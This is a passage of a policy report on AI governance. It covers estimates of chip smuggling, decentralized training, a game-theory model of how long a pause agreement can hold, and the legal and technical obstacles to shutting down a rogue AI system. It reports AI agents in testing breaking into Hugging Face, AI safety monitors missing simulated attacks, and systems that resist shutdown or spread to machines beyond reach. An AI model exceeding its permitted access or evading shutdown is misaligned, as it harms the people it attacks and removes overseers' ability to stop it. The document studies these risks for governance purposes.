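Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first began with court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers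 inside China by the amount each one probably sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

The true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI says could be between 10% and 80%. Many of the allegations also haven't been proven in court.

By the arithmetic above, even the low estimate of 290,000 H100s would be enough to reach a fixed limit of 10^24 operations in under two and a half hours. If China hid only 1% of the median estimate, or 6,600 chips, it could reach the limit in four and a half days.

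But the Chinese government could help find smuggled chips if it wanted to keep an agreement. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so it could ask buyers to declare them, and many are probably in data centres that aren't especially secret. If it wanted to cheat instead, it would already have a supply missing from the manufacturers' records. Export controls had to work without the Chinese government's help, so the 3% figure shows how badly one-sided tracking can fail. An agreement with inspectors on both sides wouldn't necessarily lose track of as many chips.

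Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the work on Plan A, thinks that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with open projects, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That is plausible while the open projects are still advancing. It is less reassuring during a pause, when they stop, and it doesn't help if a secret project becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, however far ahead the open projects are.

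### Training without a data centre

Tracking large sites works only if dangerous training has to happen at large sites. Several groups are trying to train models over the ordinary internet, on computers that different people own. This is difficult because the computers must exchange so much data during training, and home connections are thousands of times slower than the cables in a data centre.

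*Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. Contributors joined and left throughout, and none ever held the whole model. For the same computing power, the run processed 63% as much text as a data centre with H100s would have, and the finished model was nearly as good as one trained in the usual way.

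*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a much larger model, with 72 billion weights, whose training was also open to anyone who wanted to contribute. It performed competitively with similar-sized models trained in ordinary data centres. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data, and one of them, Meta's LLaMA-2, dates from 2023.

Neither project is close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models from three leading groups had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Astral Codex Ten gave a similar figure in July 2026, about 0.1% of frontier scale, and noted that the run it discussed had used proper AI chips in different locations.

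These runs are not so small by MIRI's thresholds, though. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. The *Agora* model has 8.6 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion operations, or 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is above the level at which MIRI's agreement would require approval, and about a fortieth of the level it would ban.

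A government could easily have found this run, because the organisers invited the public to join and displayed its progress on a website. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model this way would find it harder to keep the run secret than to solve the technical problems. Nobody could borrow enough devices without attracting attention, because one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Plan A's estimate, cited by Astral Codex Ten.

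The danger grows if consumer devices become much more numerous or powerful. Under Plan A, governments would consider limits once production of these devices was heading for about twice today's level, which at current growth would be in the mid-2030s. They could then cap production, or require manufacturers to design phones and laptops that can't train AI. But these estimates are for a frontier model. A volunteer network could reach a fixed level of capability much sooner, because every gain in efficiency reduces the number of computers needed.

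### Gan's agreement clock

Even if inspectors can count every chip, a pause may become harder to keep as the number of chips grows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that have agreed to stop advancing. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, begins with the time a follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped:

T* = (1/d) ln(1 + dG/a)

Here T* is the catch-up time in months, ln is the natural logarithm, and G is the gap in capability when the leader stops. The follower's own research adds a to its capability each month. Diffusion (what the follower learns from the leader) closes a share d of the remaining gap each month.

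Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 16.6 points a month, so it seems to be six months behind. But as it gets closer it has less left to copy, so the formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months.

During a pause the gap stays at 100 points, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so the follower's own research speed, a, doubles every year. If the follower starts cheating one year into the pause, a is 6.8 instead of 3.4, and the catch-up time falls to about eight months. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up as AI improves, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. After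 two years, the leader therefore has less than half as long to notice a breakout and respond, even though neither country has visibly advanced.

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. Let C be the value to a country of keeping the agreement, R the value of an open race, and B the value of a breakout that the rival doesn't answer in time. Let w be the response window in months, which equals the catch-up time if the leader can restart immediately. Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that it would expose a cheat.

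The chance of cheating for the whole window without exposure is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. A cheat who escapes gets B and one who is exposed gets R, so cheating is worth R + (B − R)e^(−mw) on average. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

m ≥ (1/w) ln[(B − R)/(C − R)].

Each country pays k for every unit of monitoring, m. It won't pay more than C − R, its gain from cooperating instead of racing, so m can't be higher than (C − R)/k. Cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than this gain.

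In Gan's example, C is 2.5, R is 1, B is 3.2 and k is 27, in arbitrary units, which makes the logarithm 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires a monitoring level m of 0.032, and the countries are willing to pay for up to 0.056. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and the requirement reaches the most they will pay for at 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

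The date moves a lot when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
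| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the agreement does not fail at month 31.8 if the monitoring cost is halved, because by then the leader is due to restart before a cheater could catch up.

### How far to trust the 19 months

Gan invented the payoffs and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of AI. In the example, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. When Gan instead uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race carries an 80% risk, the leader at first has no good reason to answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to do so isn't believable until safety research has made racing less deadly. With these risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Growing compute shortens the time to respond even when neither country's best model improves, and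 that result is more durable than the figure of 18.9 months, which isn't a forecast.

Gan's standard for monitoring is also low. In the example, a 32% chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared extinction would hardly accept those odds. To expose 90% of breakouts within a 12-month window, m would have to be about 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for in the example.

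Gan's deadline also depends on the example's assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat. But in Gan's simulation, although a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, the leader restarts on schedule after three years and is still the first to build AI that beats human experts in every field. The deadline therefore applies only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to cripple the leader's computers. If what matters is who builds such AI first, the leader has much more time.

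The model includes only two countries. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China both paused but let everyone else continue, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A third country could therefore end the pause even if both kept to it.

Perhaps the most important question is how much computing power a cheating country has. In Gan's model, the follower secretly restarts its normal research programme, and its computing power keeps growing. Under Plan A, inspectors would be in nearly all of its data centres, so it could use only the small share of chips it had hidden. This probably explains most of the difference between Gan's 12 months and Plan A's estimate of more than a decade. Gan's figure is a better guide if inspections are weak, or if a country expels the inspectors and takes back its chips.

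Gan's starting lag of six months, taken from the AI Futures Project, may also be wrong. By Raschka's count, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public model in December 2026. If the same share of the follower's progress still came from diffusion, halving the lag would halve the catch-up time to six months. That is shorter than the critical window, so the agreement in Gan's example could never start. However, unreleased models could make the real lag longer.

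### Could limits on chips and research buy more time?

Baker and colleagues think an agreement can't withhold a fixed level of capability indefinitely, and the arithmetic supports them. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, then to block the capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, governments would have to lower the limit to 10^22 FLOP after four and a half years and to 10^20 after nine. One H100 chip can perform 10^20 operations in three days. Long before the limit fell that low, inspectors would be supervising universities and small companies.

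People who favour a long halt can reply that these rates depend on how much chip production and research governments allow. If research restrictions slowed the improvement in algorithms to 1.5-fold a year, the limit wouldn't have to fall to 10^20 for about 23 years. The delay would still be temporary, but it could be long enough to be useful.

Limits on chip production address Gan's problem. The response window shrinks in the model only because the follower's research capacity keeps growing, so it would stop shrinking if the agreement stopped that growth. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers this approach to Plan A's. Governments would heavily restrict the chip supply and let algorithm research continue, which the participant thinks would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

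By contrast, the two countries in Plan A keep building chips during the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares these chips to dry tinder because, if the agreement collapses, they will make the race that follows much faster than if nobody had ever paused. Forethought thinks this matters little to somebody who already expects a race to be fatal, but a great deal to somebody who thinks the risk is around 10% and that a shortage of chips would otherwise keep progress slow.

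Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the new chips would be destroyed if the agreement collapsed. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's data centres would be too close to its rival to defend, so it would destroy them as it left. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this. Building fewer chips seems simpler, although the plan's supporters want the extra computing power so that companies can use safer but less efficient methods.

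A production halt does nothing about chips that already exist, and it makes a hidden stock more valuable because nobody else can add to theirs. With 20 million chips in the world, a secret project with 100,000 has 0.5% of the total. If production continues and the declared stock grows tenfold, the project's share falls to 0.05%. Under a halt, its share stays at 0.5%, or rises if countries dismantle the chips they have declared.

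Restricting research is harder than restricting factories, and people who want a slowdown disagree about whether to try. One critic of Plan A argues in the same discussion that somebody will probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. The critic would let only researchers with a security clearance see advanced work, much as the United States has restricted knowledge of military radar since the Second World War. The project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would still learn of the algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing.

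How much a research ban could achieve depends on where better algorithms come from. One participant who sides with Plan A estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is roughly right, a limit on chips would also slow algorithmic progress, and the table at the start of this section is too pessimistic. The evidence is thin, and the remaining 10% could include the one discovery that matters. Gan's simulations also provide some support for secrecy. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to only 13.3. Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be, and keeping an idea secret may well be harder than closing a factory.

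## Could governments switch off an AI system that is already running?

Limits on chips and research can delay new models, but they don't stop a system that is already doing harm. If the developer hosts the model and cooperates, a government can get it offline within hours, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. If nobody who controls the machines cooperates, US authorities have no lawful way to act that fast. Once thousands of people run their own copies, no government can shut down every copy.

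### Four kinds of shutdown

The developer can stop serving its model, which shuts down every copy on its own servers and on those of cloud companies that host the model for it. There may be thousands of these copies in many buildings. Copies on machines that somebody else controls are not affected.

The developer also has to notice the problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But when Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed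 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time.

A data centre or cloud company can stop a customer's AI system by closing the customer's account or switching off the machines it rents. This stops every copy the customer runs there, but not copies it runs elsewhere, and the company first has to know which customer is running the system.

Chips could also require regular authorisation from a regulator or a group of states to keep working. The authority wouldn't have to find a particular copy of the system, because withholding authorisation would stop every chip that required it. This method could stop the most copies, but nobody has built it into the world's AI chips.

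Finally, a government can order a building's network connection or power to be cut. If the order works, it stops or isolates everything in the building, including the work of customers who have done nothing wrong. Copies of the AI system in other buildings keep running.

### Why cutting the power is hard

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, examines whether US authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It arranges the possible responses in six levels, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

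| Rung | Response | Who must act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody notices in time |
| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its accounts | Developer or cloud company | Nobody has a complete list of the accounts |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
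| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre | Many companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

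A system that resisted shutdown could make several of these six escalating responses fail at once, so together they offer less protection than six independent safeguards would.

The paper mainly considers a moderately dangerous system on machines that investigators can identify. It focuses less on threats to civilisation because officials might then ignore the legal obstacles. In its example, a developer licenses the weights of a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which fine-tunes the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments. The firm doesn't realise anything is wrong. The developer's licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to switch off the modified copy.

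The remaining option is the data-centre operator, which would probably cooperate if it learned that a tenant was attacking hospitals. The example is hard only if the operator refuses, doesn't respond or doesn't believe the evidence, in which case the authorities would need a court order. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough, and call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

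Electricity law wasn't written for shutting down AI systems. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, let alone because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the system could do a lot more damage before then.

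The US government issues emergency orders about data centres' electricity to save power for other users. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order let a distributor move large customers to backup power (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Under both orders, the computers could keep running.

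Backup power is also the main physical obstacle. Data centres have batteries and generators so that a grid failure doesn't interrupt their customers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this equipment kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. To stop the computers, a government would also have to stop the generators, which probably requires the operator's help or officers inside the building.

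Suddenly disconnecting data centres could also cause problems for other electricity users, because a grid has to balance supply and demand constantly. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, calls for new reliability rules after more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid in Virginia. An order to cut off several large sites at once would therefore need careful planning.

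Investigators first have to find the machines, which may be at a small site because running a model takes little hardware. In the Brown example, they would find the right building through the firm's lease, but a private owner with one server might leave no such record.

The paper covers only US authority. A foreign government whose hospitals were under attack from a data centre in Virginia would have to ask the US government for help, and the US government would face all these obstacles. The paper also assumes that the system can't quickly resume elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power would be unlikely to work if the system could do so.

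### Would the AI Kill Switch Act help?

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a risky action by the model that its developer didn't intend, according to Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026).

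Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would apply only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

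The bill would probably do little in the Brown example. The mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the system and doesn't offer it to others. The developer might meet the conditions, but it doesn't control the modified copy. The bill also wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because that began during a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if a system is causing more damage every hour.

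Colgan and colleagues object more broadly that current proposals address who should decide to stop a system but not how to carry out the decision. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would create security risks. This objection is weak against a rule for hosted models, since their developers can already switch them off, but much stronger against a switch inside the chips.

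### Chips that need permission to run

A switch inside the chip could work even if nobody knew where the chip was. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. This design doesn't depend on an "off" signal, which might not reach a chip that is shielded or disconnected from the internet.

An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would do this through firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. A regulator would issue a licence, a small file that allows one named chip a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. The regulator would sign the file with a secret key so that the chip could check it was genuine, and each licence would work only once. After using up its cycles, the chip would halt until it received a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled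 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version in which the chip keeps working at reduced capacity.

Petrie would build the check into the circuits instead. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential function, such as addition or directing data. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, which returns a licence valid only for that number. After checking the licence's signature, the block increases its allowance of operations. It then subtracts one for every operation and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

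Anyone who wanted to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million. That is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a small share to set aside if the design works.

The switch would be slow, though. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't interrupt legitimate work. If the authority stopped renewing licences on a Monday, a chip with three days' allowance left would keep running until Thursday. It could run even longer below full speed, because the allowance counts operations, not hours. Hourly licences would stop chips sooner, but a brief network failure could then shut down services that hospitals rely on.

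Petrie's blocks would exist only in new chips. Firmware licences could arrive sooner because they use security features that chips already have, but a sophisticated attacker might need to defeat only one of those features. Owners of chips already in use would also have to install the new firmware.

Suppose chips with an off switch go on sale in 2028 and owners keep their old ones for five years. Chips without a switch would then remain in ordinary use until 2033, and some would last longer. Their share of the world's computing power would shrink, but a single copy of a model needs very little. If only 1% of today's 20 million frontier AI chips stayed in use, those 200,000 chips could run 25,000 copies at eight chips each. Older chips have less memory, so a large model might need more than eight, but they could still run thousands of copies.

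Petrie's main security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. A design that met this goal could block a large secret training run, but someone who unlocked eight chips could still run a model. Licences are therefore much more useful against big projects than against individual copies of a model.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Checking a chip's location could help authorities find it, but doesn't switch it off. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares several methods and prefers a central system that locates chips by sending them signals and timing their replies. Inspectors would then visit suspicious sites. CSET concludes that the system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would produce useful leads on smugglers. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

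Timing a chip's replies gives only its rough location, so an authority might learn that the chip is in the wrong country without learning which building to disconnect. If chips also needed licences to run, the authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip outside its approved area without knowing the address.

Location checks could cover existing chips much sooner than Petrie's switch could. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that chips already have the necessary hardware, so Nvidia would only need to update their firmware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research suggesting the update might cost less than $1 million. Scher and Thiergart, however, expect reliable checks to require new chips or an extra processor beside each old one. They probably disagree because the AI Frontiers article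 is about stopping smugglers, whereas Scher and Thiergart want checks that a powerful state can't defeat.

Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100s. Somebody could still fake a chip's location by extracting its secret key. Tee and Happel offer an early answer in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, which identifies chips by small differences in their hardware. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests. Off switches are less advanced. Petrie offers a design but no working chip, and Axios reports that the Center for New American Security, which proposed licensed chips in 2024, thinks existing versions need more protection against tampering.

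Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that negotiators included it in the annual defence bill, whose text they released on 8 December. Both chambers still had to vote, and Bloomberg expected them to pass new export controls within days.

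*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the committee approved. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could choose signals, inspections or other methods. Rehman objects that the text calls only for "periodic" inspections, so an owner might have time to move smuggled chips before inspectors arrived. A bigger limitation for shutdown is that the requirement doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest AI systems run.

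The bill also avoids creating an off switch. A passage quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, says that nobody may interpret the law as requiring a mechanism that could hinder the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The paper says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which goes further than the passage. A manufacturer could apparently still add one voluntarily, although Nvidia opposes the idea.

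The chip industry has doubts even about tracking. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the plan ignores how companies build, use and move chips.

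### Who would hold the keys?

Whoever controlled the licences could threaten to stop a rival's economy in a trade dispute or a war. Suspicion alone causes disputes, as when China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A country that believed such claims would have good reason to make its own chips, which the licensing system would not cover.

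Sabotage is another danger. Petrie warns that a thief could use stolen keys to issue unlimited licences, and that destroying every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. Backups in several countries protect against destruction but give thieves more targets. Petrie therefore suggests dividing control among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Dividing control raises the question of who can trigger a shutdown and who can veto one. If five states each held one key, they would vote on whether the chips may keep running, rather than on whether to switch them off, because the chips stop by default.

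| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Refusals or lost keys that stop the chips | Keys a thief needs to run chips freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

If one state's signature is enough to keep the chips running, every state has a veto over a shutdown, and a thief needs only one key. If all five must sign, any state can shut down everybody's chips, and losing one key would shut them down by accident. Requiring three signatures is a reasonable compromise among five states, but two states have no middle option. The United States and China would have to either give each other a veto over a shutdown or let each stop the other's chips. Neither government is likely to let the other stop its chips, so the veto seems more realistic, even though it might prevent a shutdown when they most needed one.

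They would also have to settle this before the chips are made, because Petrie's design builds the authority's public key, which the chip uses to check signatures, into the circuit. If chips were made with only an American key, a later treaty couldn't simply add a Chinese one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine chip licences with tracking and legal restrictions, but acknowledges that the political will and some of the technology don't exist yet. One option is for hardware to shut down a large cluster automatically when it exceeds an agreed threshold. No government would have to make a decision during the crisis, but a harmful system running on a few chips would never reach the threshold. The proposal is mainly meant to prevent dangerous training rather than stop finished models.

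### How quickly could states agree on the evidence?

A shared off switch is useful only if its owners can agree that there is an emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. No international body has the authority to declare one on everyone's behalf and order a shutdown.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, with possibly catastrophic results. It finds no consensus on which abilities could lead to this or on the best warning signs. AI companies' safety policies take different approaches, and no clear threshold exists for declaring an emergency, so even experts might disagree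 about when to declare one.

The evidence would also come mostly from the developer. Detection relies on pre-release tests and the company's own monitoring, and outsiders check little of either. A rival government might suspect the company of exaggerating a danger to get a competitor's model banned, or of hiding one to protect its own. Dangers from open-weight models are even harder to detect, because there may be nobody monitoring the copy that causes the harm.

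The dispute over Fable 5 took 18 days to resolve, although it involved only one jailbreak, one company and one government. Two rival governments would probably need longer unless they had agreed on the rules beforehand. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, compulsory incident reports, escalation procedures that companies practise regularly, and better coordination between countries. The United States and China could send warnings through the incident channel they have announced, but the government receiving a warning would still have to believe it.

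States could spend less time arguing over whether to switch off a system if they treated a temporary pause separately from a permanent shutdown. For example, they could agree in advance that a confirmed hack of several hospitals justifies slowing the system for 48 hours while both sides examine the evidence. A false alarm would then be disruptive but not disastrous. This works best if one company hosts the system, because it can slow that model without affecting its others.

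China and the United States have both begun to plan for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In the United States, RAND runs exercises called *Day After AGI*, in which participants act as the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI as capable as people at most mental work. The exercises rehearse decisions within one government, and governments that shared an off switch would need to hold similar exercises together.

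Any shutdown also interrupts the services that depend on the system. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists this dependence as one reason a system becomes hard to switch off. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, most customers could fall back on its older models. Disabling chips through their licences would leave no such fallback, because it would stop every program on them. The authority could exempt chips that serve hospitals, but those chips could then also run the dangerous system. Governments would need to know in advance which services can't stop and give them a safe, tested alternative.

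### From one copy to thousands

If one company controls every copy of a system, a government has to persuade or compel only that company, which can switch off 10,000 copies almost as easily as one. If the developer licenses the weights to 20 firms in several countries, all 20 have to act, and any firm that refuses or doesn't respond leaves the authorities with the problem described in the Brown paper.

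Stopping thousands of independent copies would be much harder. Suppose 1,000 people each run one, and the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others. They would still miss ten on average, and their chance of stopping all 1,000 would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, they could miss no more than about one copy in 10,000. Nothing in the evidence on tracking or courts suggests they could do that well.

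As with a ban on published models, stopping 99% of the copies would prevent most mass fraud, but it wouldn't be enough if one remaining copy could shut down a power grid or help somebody make a pathogen.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, considers what a state might do about a dangerous AI system spread across the world. One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which could damage electronics over a large area. The others are shutting down the global internet and deploying a specialised AI against the system. In principle, a single state could attempt any of these quickly without other states' consent. The pulse and the internet shutdown would do enormous harm to everyone else, and the shutdown would leave each copy of the system running on its own machine, able to reconnect when the network returned.

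## Which proposals depend on a few controlling actors?

Nearly all of them do. Plans to control advanced AI across borders mostly work only while a few companies or countries hold something that everybody else needs, such as a model's weights or the factories that make chips. The plans differ in what that scarce thing is, and therefore in how long they can last. Four questions help to compare them:

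1. What scarce thing does the proposal control?
2. How many actors have to comply?
3. How much can one defector undo?
4. Does the proposal fail suddenly or weaken gradually as the capability spreads?

A ban on publishing model weights requires only a handful of developers to comply, but it can fail suddenly. If any one of them publishes its weights, people around the world can copy the file within hours. An export ban on chips weakens gradually, because each smuggled shipment adds only the chips it contains.

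### Why nuclear safeguards work

People who propose AI treaties often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations agency that checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are scarce. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type a bomb needs, and separating it takes a large plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then extracted in a chemical plant. Both are radioactive, so inspectors can identify and measure them with instruments.

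That makes a kind of bookkeeping possible. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how each facility lists the type, quantity, form and location of its material, and how the agency compares the list with what its inspectors find. The basic sum is

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 100, it should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 511, nine kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the plant would have to explain the difference.

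Every country with significant nuclear material has to comply, but few have plants that can make fissile material. A country that defects does limited damage. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, but any country that wanted to follow it still needed its own fissile material.

Like fissile material, and unlike model weights, AI chips can be counted and can't be copied. But a bomb still takes kilograms of fissile material, as it did in 1945, while the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell 2.8-fold a year, as the 2024 estimate suggests for training compute, eight kilograms would shrink in ten years to about a quarter of a gram, too little for any inspector to keep track of.

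### Which of the IAEA's tools would work for AI?

Krawec examines 24 of the agency's tools that don't involve measuring fissile material, and assesses how hard an AI version of each would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start.

Krawec rates an AI version of the IAEA's database of open-source information as the most feasible of three worked examples. The IAEA's software collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts check the labels and discard irrelevant items. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments, and researchers could build it without anyone's consent.

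Voluntary reporting gets a middling rating. Countries can tell the IAEA more than they are required to, for instance about uranium exports. AI developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports or summaries of the compute they used. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one.

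The easiest tools would reveal the least about a determined cheat. A database of public information would miss a project that nobody has written about, and a company that reports voluntarily can leave out whatever it likes. Krawec proposes comparing sources, as the IAEA does, so that a false declaration conflicts with other evidence. The low rating for inventories reflects institutional obstacles more than technical ones; Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips almost at once if governments let them in.

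An open-source database would still work after a capability had spread, because a company that wants people to use its open-weight model has to announce it. The database would track the spread well, but it couldn't slow it.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

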